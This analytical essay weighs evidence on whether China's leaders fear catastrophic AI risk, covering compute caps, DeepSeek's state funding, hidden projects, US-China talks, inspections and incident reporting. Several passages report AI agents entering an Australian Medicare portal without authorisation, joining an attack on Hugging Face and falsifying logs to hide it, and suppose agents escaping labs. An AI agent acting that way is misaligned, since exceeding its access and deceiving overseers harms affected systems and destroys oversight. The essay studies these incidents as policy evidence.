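Restraint is a deliberate gap between what Chinese labs could train and what they do train. It would count as evidence for claim (b) only if labs had advanced chips they could use, whether bought abroad or made in China, and the government decided not to use them to train the most capable models.

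Labs that held back on training could still use their chips to run existing models for customers. But they already have commercial reasons to do that, so a shift from training to running models would be poor evidence of restraint unless the government had ordered it. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that Chinese compute was already stretched thin and mostly went to current projects, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). Nobody at the event treated this shortage as a sign of caution.

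A published cap on the size of training runs would be easier to interpret, provided it was low enough to rule out runs that labs could otherwise do. Suppose the best-equipped Chinese lab could manage a training run of 10 units of computation. A cap of 30 would not restrict the lab, though it might look responsible at a summit. A cap of 5 would halve the largest run the lab could do. But if the chip shortage had already limited the lab to 6, the same cap would reduce its largest run by only 1.

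A compute cap that requires little sacrifice today may require much more later. Asia Society cites congressional projections that China will be able to make chips equal to the H200 in 2028. A cynical government could therefore publish a low cap now for diplomatic credit and abandon the cap when the new factories open, while a sincere one would keep it. Someone who argues that China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk could make a testable prediction that Beijing will publish a cap before the end of 2027, that the cap will be lower than the compute at least one Chinese lab has already used to train a model, and that it will still be in force at the end of 2029. That prediction may be optimistic.

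### Whether resources are centralising

In early 2025, an anonymous ChinaTalk author wrote that radical centralisation of resources, together with a change in public tone, could be a sign that China had begun to race. Much has changed since then, with some changes pointing towards a race and others away from one.

| | Early 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's outside capital | None | About 150 billion yuan over two rounds |
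| State holding in DeepSeek | None | A state AI fund with voting rights |
| Systems built with state support or by Huawei | Ministry projects with 1,024 chips | Huawei's 8,192-chip system, shown in July |
| Where the chips are | Over a million added in 2024, mostly scattered | About 10,000 H200s at each of several companies; 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Official wording | "General AI", which could mean general-purpose AI | AGI listed separately from general-purpose models |

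Money has become more concentrated. DeepSeek's first funding round brought in over 50 billion yuan. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reported that its second was reaching about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in October, and that many of the investors had state backing. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) reported that the two rounds spanned six months. In January 2025, the Bank of China promised to put 1 trillion yuan over five years into the entire AI industry, including robots and new materials, or an average of 200 billion a year. DeepSeek's two rounds total about three-quarters of that annual average, raised in six months.

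The state's part in this is real but limited. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying a report by The Information, says that most first-round investors had to put their money into a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up. Beijing evidently wanted a voice in the company.

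It didn't take over the company, though. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder kept control and repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing AGI. The biggest outside investors in the second round were the battery maker CATL and Tencent, which owns WeChat. DeepSeek is also preparing to list on a stock exchange in Shanghai, which would oblige it to publish far more about itself than it does now. These arrangements would be strange for a secret state program to build AGI.

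The pattern elsewhere looks like Chinese industrial policy as usual. Asia Society found that central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, and that start-ups are resisting because state ownership puts off foreign customers. Superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An official with those targets will want an AI company in his city but has no particular reason to care whether it builds AGI.

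Chips are the weakest part of the case for centralisation. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which appeared in July, links up to 8,192 chips. That is eight times the ministry's target for 2025 but about a twelfth of the 100,000-chip threshold suggested earlier. Operators could presumably link several of these systems to exceed 8,192 chips, but each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Paul Triolo, who examined the system for Asia Society, expected its first users to be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies and other organisations that need Chinese hardware, rather than the independent frontier labs. If a state-backed cluster of 100,000 advanced chips exists, nobody seems to have reported it.

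The H200s are stronger evidence because Beijing controlled their distribution. With 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, it could have let them all in for one lab. Instead, several internet companies got about 10,000 each. Either Beijing wanted to concentrate its resources and passed up an easy chance to do so, or it didn't have that aim.

This may change as Chinese factories produce more chips. Triolo expects the government to work with Huawei, other chip designers and the chipmaker SMIC to decide who gets the most advanced production. If foreign chips stay scarce, those decisions will largely determine which labs can train large models. If one lab got most of the supply two years in a row, that would meet ChinaTalk's condition on any reasonable reading of "radically".

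### What officials and lab leaders say about self-training models

The change of tone has been modest. According to ChinaTalk's later study of self-improvement, the 2026 Five-Year Plan distinguishes AGI from "general-purpose large models", so the old argument that officials only meant general-purpose AI is now weak. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. ChinaTalk concluded that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" means convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

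Lab leaders talk more boldly, especially about models that help to train themselves. At the January event, Lin said self-learning would be at the core of the next big advance. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought self-learning had already begun but called it a gradual evolution, and he named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead. Tang Jie of Z.AI said the gap with American models might not have narrowed. He also called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to make models more intelligent, as one might expect from someone short of chips. His plan in July to spend two years on self-improving AI fits that view, since the attraction is getting more intelligence out of the same hardware.

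Lin also worried aloud that a model that can act on its own would be more dangerous than one that says the wrong thing. This is decent evidence that people inside Chinese labs have thought about losing control, but not that anyone in government told them to pursue self-learning or to be careful with it.

Tone may be a bad indicator. ChinaTalk found two Chinese organisations doing work that looks a lot like what Americans call AI self-improvement, though without using the term. MiniMax claimed in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered over 100 new model designs in two days. The institute presented its work as helping the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. ChinaTalk doesn't think these organisations were hiding anything. Labs automate programming because it saves time, whatever they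 believe about AGI. But an analyst waiting for Chinese officials to announce a race could miss one that had already started under another name.

On balance, ChinaTalk's condition hasn't been met. Capital is concentrating in one company and the state has bought some influence over it, but the chips remain dispersed and the official language is still cautious. For now this looks like ordinary industrial policy with an unusually well-funded national champion. The likelihood ratio for claim (d) is probably a little above 1, and it would be higher if the state fund started telling DeepSeek what to train.

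### What a hidden project would leave in view

All of this is public. A determined hawk will say that the state could be running the real effort elsewhere, in secret, while Beijing professes restraint. The lack of public evidence can't rule out such covert racing, which is hidden by definition.

A large AI project still has to exist somewhere. In general terms, outsiders could watch for:

- construction of large data centres with no obvious commercial owner
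- new power supply and cooling on a scale that fits such a site
- purchases of chips, memory and networking equipment that exceed what known projects need
- well-known researchers changing employers or ceasing to publish at about the same time

All of these signs have innocent explanations. China builds data centres for ordinary business, and companies protect trade secrets by stopping their staff from publishing. Several signs at one site would be more persuasive than any of them alone, but even then the site might belong to a military programme that had nothing to do with AGI.

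Finished models can also contain traces of how companies made them. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that anyone can download, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips despite the American export ban. The study depended on the developers publishing their models, which a secret project wouldn't do. The finding also suggests that companies got round American rules, which they might do with or without Beijing's help.

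There is a more basic reason to doubt a large hidden race. Beijing openly refuses to slow down, so a project to build AGI quickly would contradict nothing it has said. It might still hide such a project to protect it from sabotage or further sanctions. But it would have a much stronger incentive to hide one after signing an agreement to slow down, so hawks ought to become more suspicious if Beijing signs.

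### How much silence is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a hidden project exists. If it does, outsiders have a 30% chance of finding it within a year. If it doesn't, they never raise a false alarm. A year passes and they find nothing.

That silence could mean that a project existed and escaped notice (probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28) or that there was no project (probability 0.6). The total probability of silence was therefore 0.28 + 0.6 = 0.88, so the chance that a project exists is now 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%.

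That is a real drop but a small one. Someone who started at 70% would still be at 62%. The result depends heavily on how good outsiders are at finding things:

| Chance of finding a hidden project within a year | Belief after a silent year, starting from 40% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 12% |

The two camps would do better to argue about the first column than about what an absence of signs means. A hawk who thinks detection is nearly hopeless can reasonably ignore a year without signs of a hidden race, but he should admit that he has no way of finding out if he is wrong. An advocate who thinks satellites and spies would find almost anything should be willing to say how often they have found such things before. The known cases are a biased guide, because nobody can count the projects that were never found.

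More years without a discovery may not settle whether a hidden project exists. If each year brought an independent 30% chance of discovery, the 40% belief would fall to about 25% after two years and 19% after three, and would eventually approach zero. But a project that was well hidden in its first year will probably be well hidden in its second. Suppose half of all possible hidden projects are careless, with a 60% chance of discovery each year, and outsiders can never find the other half. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, so the belief still drops to 32%. After that it falls much more slowly, to 28% and then 26%, and it never falls below 25%. Repeating the same search mostly rules out the projects it could find. Getting below 25% would take a new kind of search, which monitoring under a treaty could provide.

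The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. If analysts had a 5% chance each year of announcing a hidden project that didn't exist, silence would still leave the belief at about 33%, but an alarm would raise it only to 80% rather than to certainty. False alarms matter here because analysts who expect a hidden project can mistake a large data centre in the desert for evidence of one.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

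Chinese companies have also found a way to make progress that compute figures would miss. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused six of them of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the activity back to 2024. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

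China denied the accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, attributed the country's progress to its own scientific self-reliance and told Washington to stop making "false accusations". Beijing also argued that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the United States objects to distilling somebody else's model on a huge scale and without permission.

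The accusers have interests at stake. The White House made a similar charge in April, before Trump went to Beijing, and the September charge came shortly before Xi was due in the United States. Anthropic says it has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese labs, but it is not a neutral source. Even so, the charge is unlikely to be baseless. Chinese companies are short of compute, and the NSA says distillation lets them narrow the gap without paying for the computing power, electricity and research that the original models needed.

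If that is right, compute is a weaker measure of restraint even without export controls. A lab could keep every training run below a published cap and still catch up by learning from American models. A cap would work as a test of restraint only if it also covered copying, or if American companies got much better at preventing copying.

The charge is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up, which hardly anyone disputes, but weaker evidence that the state is directing a race. CyberScoop reports that the agencies took the scale of the copying as a sign that it was a critical part of Chinese industrial policy. But six rival companies would probably all copy the best models available if it was cheap and nobody stopped them, with or without a policy. Copying also helps a lab approach the leader, but to pull ahead, the lab would need to learn something it couldn't get from the leader's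 model.

The accusation is almost no evidence either way on claim (a), that China's leaders believe in the catastrophe, because people would like a cheaper way to build AI whether or not they fear it. It counts slightly against Beijing on claim (b). If officials knew about the copying, they could have slowed their labs by stopping it, and they didn't. But even a government willing to make sacrifices might not start with this one, which would mostly please its rival. If a willing government had an 80% chance of tolerating the copying and an unwilling one had a 95% chance, an advocate who began at 60% on claim (b) should drop to about 56%.

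The charge could matter most for claim (c), that Beijing would keep a promise nobody could check. The denial is more relevant here than the copying, which doesn't break any promise by the Chinese government, since the companies allegedly evaded the rules of private American firms. If Chinese officials knew what the companies were doing and called the accusation false anyway, then they said something untrue about AI when they thought no one could prove it. But the agencies said only "likely", and an advocate can reasonably wait for stronger evidence. An intercepted message showing that officials knew, or a Chinese regulator fining one of the six companies, would move the argument further than evidence of more copying.

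## Inspections and conduct in an AI incident

By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to keep talking about AI risk and to warn each other about accidents. Neither seems to have publicly asked the other to let inspectors in. The record therefore doesn't yet support either the hawks' claim that Beijing would refuse inspections or the cooperation advocates' claim that it would accept them.

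### Three summits

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, but presented this as its own finding, not an announcement by either government. A few days later Beijing confirmed a smaller step, a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

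Chinese and US teams discussed AI in September, just before Xi Jinping's return visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of consultations on trade. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called them the first AI dialogue between the two countries and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

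After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments each published their own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

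The larger difference was over a name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. The name itself is unimportant, but the White House apparently mistook politeness for agreement, which is a reason to be cautious about later agreements that only the American side has described.

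Nine days before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails", and Bessent described an understanding that humans would stay involved in major military decisions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The military understanding appeared in no written statement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

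China's state news agency, Xinhua, published a much less detailed account. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails, military AI, testing methods, or whether the dialogue promised for November took place.

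Until a Chinese text confirms the joint guardrails, they should barely change anyone's estimate of claim (b), that China's leaders would accept losses to prevent a catastrophe. Only the Americans have announced the guardrails, so Beijing could drop them without going back on anything it had told its own public. This holds even though, as an advocate can fairly point out, Chinese accounts of summits are usually brief.

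The incident channel has better support because both governments put it in writing, but it wasn't working by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, and that senior officials were still relying largely on direct contact. After the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the arrangement's scope and operation were unclear.

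No further agreement on AI seems to have become public by early December. On 4 December Trump said he expected China to be represented at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Trump* (2026) from Sputnik Türkiye, a Russian state-owned outlet. He and Xi are due to meet there for the fourth time this year. They have tariff cuts to finish and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, so they may spend little time on AI. For this dispute, the most useful result would be a written definition of an incident and a named contact office in each country.

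### From talks to resident evaluators

Talks and warnings are the least intrusive forms of cooperation. Sharing methods for testing models would demand more of the two countries. They could go further by monitoring each other's data centres remotely, sending inspectors, or placing outside evaluators inside AI labs for months at a time.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how extensive inspections could be. It would ban large training runs. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (an earlier version of the H200, with less memory) would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Sixteen such chips fit in a single rack, so the treaty would apply to university departments and small companies as well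 as DeepSeek.

| Step | China's position | America's position |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Accepted | Accepted |
| Notices of incidents | Accepted, but not working by mid-November | Accepted, but not working by mid-November |
| Shared testing methods | No public answer | Bessent expects an exchange |
| Remote monitoring of chips or data centres | No known request | No known offer |
| Visits by foreign inspectors | No known request | No known offer |
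| Outside evaluators inside labs | No known request | Anthropic has agreed to host some; the government has made no known offer to Chinese evaluators |

Beijing has refused to slow down, but it hasn't publicly refused anything in this table. Some American specialists doubt that the lower half of the table will be on offer soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

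The American record on inspections is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, but presumably not ones sent by the Chinese government. The equivalent step for China would be to put independent Chinese evaluators inside DeepSeek. Beijing would accept that more easily than foreign inspectors, but hawks would reasonably question how independent the evaluators were.

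VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That would presumably include an international inspectorate. His opposition makes Chinese offers harder to interpret, because Beijing can safely propose what it expects Washington to reject.

To use invented numbers again, suppose mutual inspections would do Beijing 100 units of harm through lost secrets and lost freedom to act, and Beijing thinks Washington has a 5% chance of accepting them. Proposing them then carries an expected loss of 5, which a cynical government might gladly accept for the good publicity. If Washington had already committed itself and Beijing thought the chance was 90%, the expected loss would be 90. The same reasoning makes Xi's remarks in September somewhat weaker evidence that he fears catastrophic AI risk. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*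 (2026) describes him urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them. Xi may have been sincere, but he ran little risk that Trump would ask him to sign an agreement.

Hawks who want a serious test of Beijing therefore have a reason to want Washington to say which inspections it would accept at home.

### What a refusal would mean

Suppose Washington asked for inspections and Beijing refused. A hawk would take the refusal as a sign that Beijing had something to hide or was less worried than it claimed, because inspections would go both ways and a government afraid of catastrophe would want to know what its rival is building. China's state security minister has warned that advanced American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure. If he believes that, the hawk would argue, he should want inspectors in American labs.

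China would have something to hide even if it were sincere, though. Inspectors could learn how its labs get so much out of so few chips, which is one of their main advantages. They could also learn how well Huawei's systems really work.

They would also find out which American chips the labs were using. That information would be useful to the officials who enforce export controls, which were getting tighter during the talks. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries. According to VOA, the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, and a Chinese spokeswoman replied that Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The next day Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. After the summit, Bessent said American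 labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne. A Chinese official who heard all this in one week could reasonably suspect that an inspector's list of chips would end up at the Commerce Department.

The United States has balked at inspections for similar reasons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a treaty to abolish intermediate-range missiles, and demanded the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere in the Soviet Union. When the Soviets accepted the idea in 1987, the administration backed away from it, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Ronald Reagan still signed the treaty that December, with narrower inspections, so backing away was poor evidence that he didn't want the missiles gone.

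A hawk can use the same history, since the two sides did agree on terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both China and the United States have joined, lets a country under inspection cover sensitive equipment and negotiate access to particular rooms. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to bargain over terms than to reject inspections altogether.

Beijing's refusal of a limited inspection request would mean more than its refusal of a demand for everything in MIRI's draft. A limited request could be for visits to one agreed data centre in each country, with sensitive equipment covered and a ban on using the findings to enforce export controls.

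| | MIRI's terms | Limited request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sincere government refuses | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that a cynical government refuses | 97% | 85% |
| Hawk's belief in claim (b) after a refusal, starting from 10% | about 8% | about 4% |
| Advocate's belief after a refusal, starting from 60% | about 55% | about 35% |
| Hawk's belief after an acceptance | about 43% | about 34% |
| Advocate's belief after an acceptance | about 91% | about 88% |

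On these made-up figures, outsiders would learn very little if Beijing refused MIRI's terms, because even a sincere government would probably refuse them. If Beijing refused the limited request, the advocate would no longer think claim (b) more likely than not. Accepting it would be nearly as informative as accepting the full treaty. An actual halt to superintelligence may well need terms as strict as MIRI's, but a government that wants to find out what Beijing is willing to do should ask for less first.

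A counteroffer would also be informative. If Beijing's real objection is to espionage, it should be able to propose another arrangement, such as inspectors from a third country or sealed devices that report only whether a data centre is carrying out a large training run. An advocate could say in advance that she would lower her estimate if Beijing flatly refused the limited request and made no counteroffer within a year, and a hawk should be able to say that a workable counteroffer would raise his. If Washington rejected the ban on using inspections for export enforcement, Beijing's complaint about containment would look much stronger.

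### What counts as an incident

An accident would test Beijing sooner than an inspection treaty would, because a treaty requires negotiation. But an accident won't be a useful test if the two sides haven't already agreed on what to report, and the September texts don't define an incident.

Specialists have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

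If a Chinese AI agent unintentionally got into an American state government's website and copied some files without damaging anything, Triolo's threshold would require Beijing to report it, but Chan's probably wouldn't. If Beijing stayed silent, hawks could call that a cover-up while advocates defended it as a reasonable reading of the agreement, and both would be right by their own definitions.

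Triolo's threshold covers break-ins in either country, so the American government would have had to tell Beijing about the July attack on Hugging Face, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part. American officials may not want to report such attacks, but if they settle for a higher threshold, they can't later hold Beijing to the lower one.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo points out that each country would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. Until China has such rules and enforces them, Beijing could fail to pass on a warning simply because the lab hadn't reported the incident.

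### What to record

The most useful evidence of how Beijing handled an AI incident would be how soon it told the US government, whether it admitted the cause, whether the lab stopped training, and whether outsiders got the data. American conduct in 2026 provides a limited baseline for all four.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, which was 10 to 40 days after learning of it and 10 to 14 weeks after it happened. Australia is a close American ally, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with its government.

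Anyone who would treat a six-week delay by a Chinese lab as proof of bad faith has to explain why OpenAI's delay isn't also proof. A company may need weeks to work out what its agent did, who was affected and what its lawyers will let it say, and that applies to a Chinese company as much as to OpenAI.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI dealt with Australia directly. A Chinese lab would more likely tell Beijing, which would then decide whether to tell Washington. An observer should record the lab's delay and Beijing's delay separately. The lab's delay can be compared with OpenAI's. Beijing's is evidence about China's leaders, but there will be no American delay to compare it with until Washington has had to report an incident to Beijing.

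OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack provides the rest of the baseline. The company acknowledged that its agents were responsible, paused part of its training for two weeks, and let METR publish an investigation about six weeks after the attack.

| What to record | American baseline in 2026 | What would be better evidence of Chinese concern |
|---|---|---|
| Days from discovery to telling the affected government | 10 to 40, by a company | Beijing tells Washington within a week of learning of it |
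| Whether anyone admits the cause | OpenAI acknowledged that its agents did it | Beijing says that a Chinese lab lost control of its model |
| Whether training stops | A partial pause of two weeks, chosen by the company | The state orders a stop until the lab has fixed the fault |
| Whether outsiders get data | An American group published a report after six weeks | Foreign specialists can examine the agents' records |

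For the second row, it would be fairer to record whether Beijing corrected itself once it had better information than to score its first explanation alone. VOA, citing Reuters, says that the agents at Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. If a Chinese agent did the same, even an honest government might give the wrong cause at first.

Self-interest could explain even a perfect score on the first row. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A Chinese government that did not fear catastrophic AI risk would still have a strong reason to call Washington at once, to avoid retaliation.

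The call is stronger evidence of sincerity when Washington would never have found out otherwise. Suppose American engineers have already detected a Chinese agent in a power company's network. A sincere government might have an 80% chance of reporting it promptly, and a cynical one a 65% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises the hawk's estimate that the government is sincere from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose the agent escaped inside a Chinese lab and no foreigner knew. A sincere government might have only a 30% chance of reporting that, and a cynical one perhaps 3%. The ratio is then 10, which raises the hawk's estimate from 10% to about 53%.

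A report of that second kind would also be rare evidence for claim (c), that Beijing would keep an agreement when nobody could observe it breaking one, because Beijing could have withheld the report without anyone noticing. A leak showing that Beijing had known about a serious escape and said nothing, despite an agreed rule that covered it, would be equally strong evidence against (c), and an advocate would have to lower her estimate by a lot. An absence of reports through the channel can't show whether China had no accidents or concealed them.

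### The COVID-19 precedent

Hawks can point to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when China did a bad job of warning the world. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but other countries didn't get it until 11 January, when a team led by the scientist Zhang Yongzhen released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. An escaped AI would embarrass Beijing too, so hawks expect the same delays.

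The reply is that much of the early concealment was local. Officials in Wuhan had careers to protect, and they played down the outbreak to their superiors as well as to the public. The national authorities were in touch with the World Health Organization and American health officials in the first days of January. On 23 January they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, which showed that they were willing to accept enormous losses to contain a danger.

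This defence covers only part of the delay. In a speech that *Qiushi* later published, Xi said he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January. The leadership therefore knew of a serious problem 13 days before the public confirmation, although it may not have been sure how easily the virus spread.

The pandemic complicates both camps' arguments. The lockdown supports something like claim (b), at least for a danger already killing people in China. It doesn't show that Beijing would sacrifice as much to prevent a disaster that hadn't happened yet, which restraint on AI would require. The hawk's stronger evidence is about openness. A year into the pandemic, World Health Organization investigators still couldn't get the raw data they wanted on the earliest patients. Based on that record, Beijing is most likely to fall short on the last row of the table.

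The precedent also suggests that a delay before Beijing learns of an AI incident would be weak evidence about its leaders' views. The people closest to an accident usually have the most to lose from reporting it, whether they work in a Wuhan hospital, a Chinese AI lab or OpenAI, so such a delay is likely whether or not China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk. A delay after Beijing learns of the incident would be better evidence, but outsiders will often need leaks or later records to find out when Beijing learned of it.

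### Using the channel before an accident

The US and Chinese governments could start producing evidence before a disaster happens. Experts told VOA that even an initial exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices could show that both governments were serious about keeping the channel open. The US could go first by sending China a full account of the Hugging Face and Australian cases, much of which is already public.

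If Beijing replied with an account of a Chinese incident that no foreigner had heard of, hawks should give that more weight than another speech about human control. Beijing might instead reply that Chinese labs had had no such incidents, which could well be true in December 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones. If that is right, Chinese labs should have agents capable of a similar attack by about February 2027, and a report of no incidents would become harder to believe each month after that.

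## Whether people in such disputes change their minds

All these tests assume that whoever sets one will accept the result. In April 1953, a few weeks after Stalin's death, President Eisenhower set a fairly clear test for the Soviet Union. He said in a speech that either signing a treaty for Austria or releasing prisoners from the Second World War would be an impressive sign of sincere intent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in May 1955 and sent home the last large group of German prisoners that winter.

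Even so, Ullrich concludes in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union until 1956. Eisenhower had named the acts he wanted to see, but he hadn't said how much they would change his view, so nobody could hold him to changing it.

### Friendly acts read as weakness

Dulles is the classic case of a statesman who could fit almost any evidence into his existing view of an enemy. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, compared Dulles's general outlook with his statements about the Soviet Union. When Dulles thought Moscow was acting friendlier, he tended to attribute it to Soviet weakness or failure, and his low opinion of the Soviet system did not change. For example, when Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles replied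 that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Political scientists call this way of thinking an inherent bad faith model. Someone who holds it sees hostile acts as confirmation, and friendly acts too, because they assume an enemy acts friendly only out of weakness or as part of a plot. A China hawk reasoning this way would attribute a halted training run to a shortage of chips, and an offer of inspections to Beijing's fear of falling further behind.

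Holsti's case shows that an experienced, well-informed person can think this way for years, but it covers only one man, so it can't show how common the habit is. It also relies on Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state who wants his allies to keep spending on defence has reasons to play down good news from Moscow. Dulles may also have been partly right, because the Soviet economy did need the workers. Ullrich's date suggests that even Dulles changed his mind eventually, though he could have revised his picture of Soviet ideology and still distrusted each Soviet offer.

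Better evidence on how common the habit is among ordinary Americans comes from *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019), which reports two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to update their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. The costly signals therefore pushed people's beliefs further apart, although the standard theory implies that a large enough sacrifice is convincing on its own.

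But the gap can widen even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose a Chinese concession doubles everybody's odds that Beijing is sincere. A hawk who starts at 10% goes to 18%, and an advocate who starts at 60% goes to 75%. The gap grows from 50 points to 57, even though both gave the concession the same weight.

A second finding is harder to explain this way. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but they didn't see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Someone with the same bias would treat one new Chinese data centre as proof of an AI race, but wouldn't see the closure of one as a sign of restraint.

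AI specialists know more about China and AI than the general public does, which might protect them from these habits or might only give them better excuses. The closest test is an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that costly signals shifted the judgments of both the politicians and the Israeli public, so we can probably learn something about elites from surveys of the public. But those signals were about resolve, a country's willingness to stand firm, whereas the question about China is whether a sacrifice can reassure others.

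### How experts survive a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who are more like the participants in this debate. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over many years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked some of them beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view of a country was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those two answers give a likelihood ratio, which Tetlock could use to calculate how much each expert should revise their view once the outcome was known.

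Many of those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than their own estimates implied they should. Some said that the event they had predicted had almost happened or would still happen later. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said that they had made the right mistake because it was safer to overestimate the Soviet threat than to underestimate it.

Some of these excuses are sometimes true. But experts use them mainly when their forecasts fail, and seldom ask whether a forecast that came true did so by luck. The excuse about timing is especially easy for people arguing about China to use, because hardly any of them have set a deadline for their predictions.

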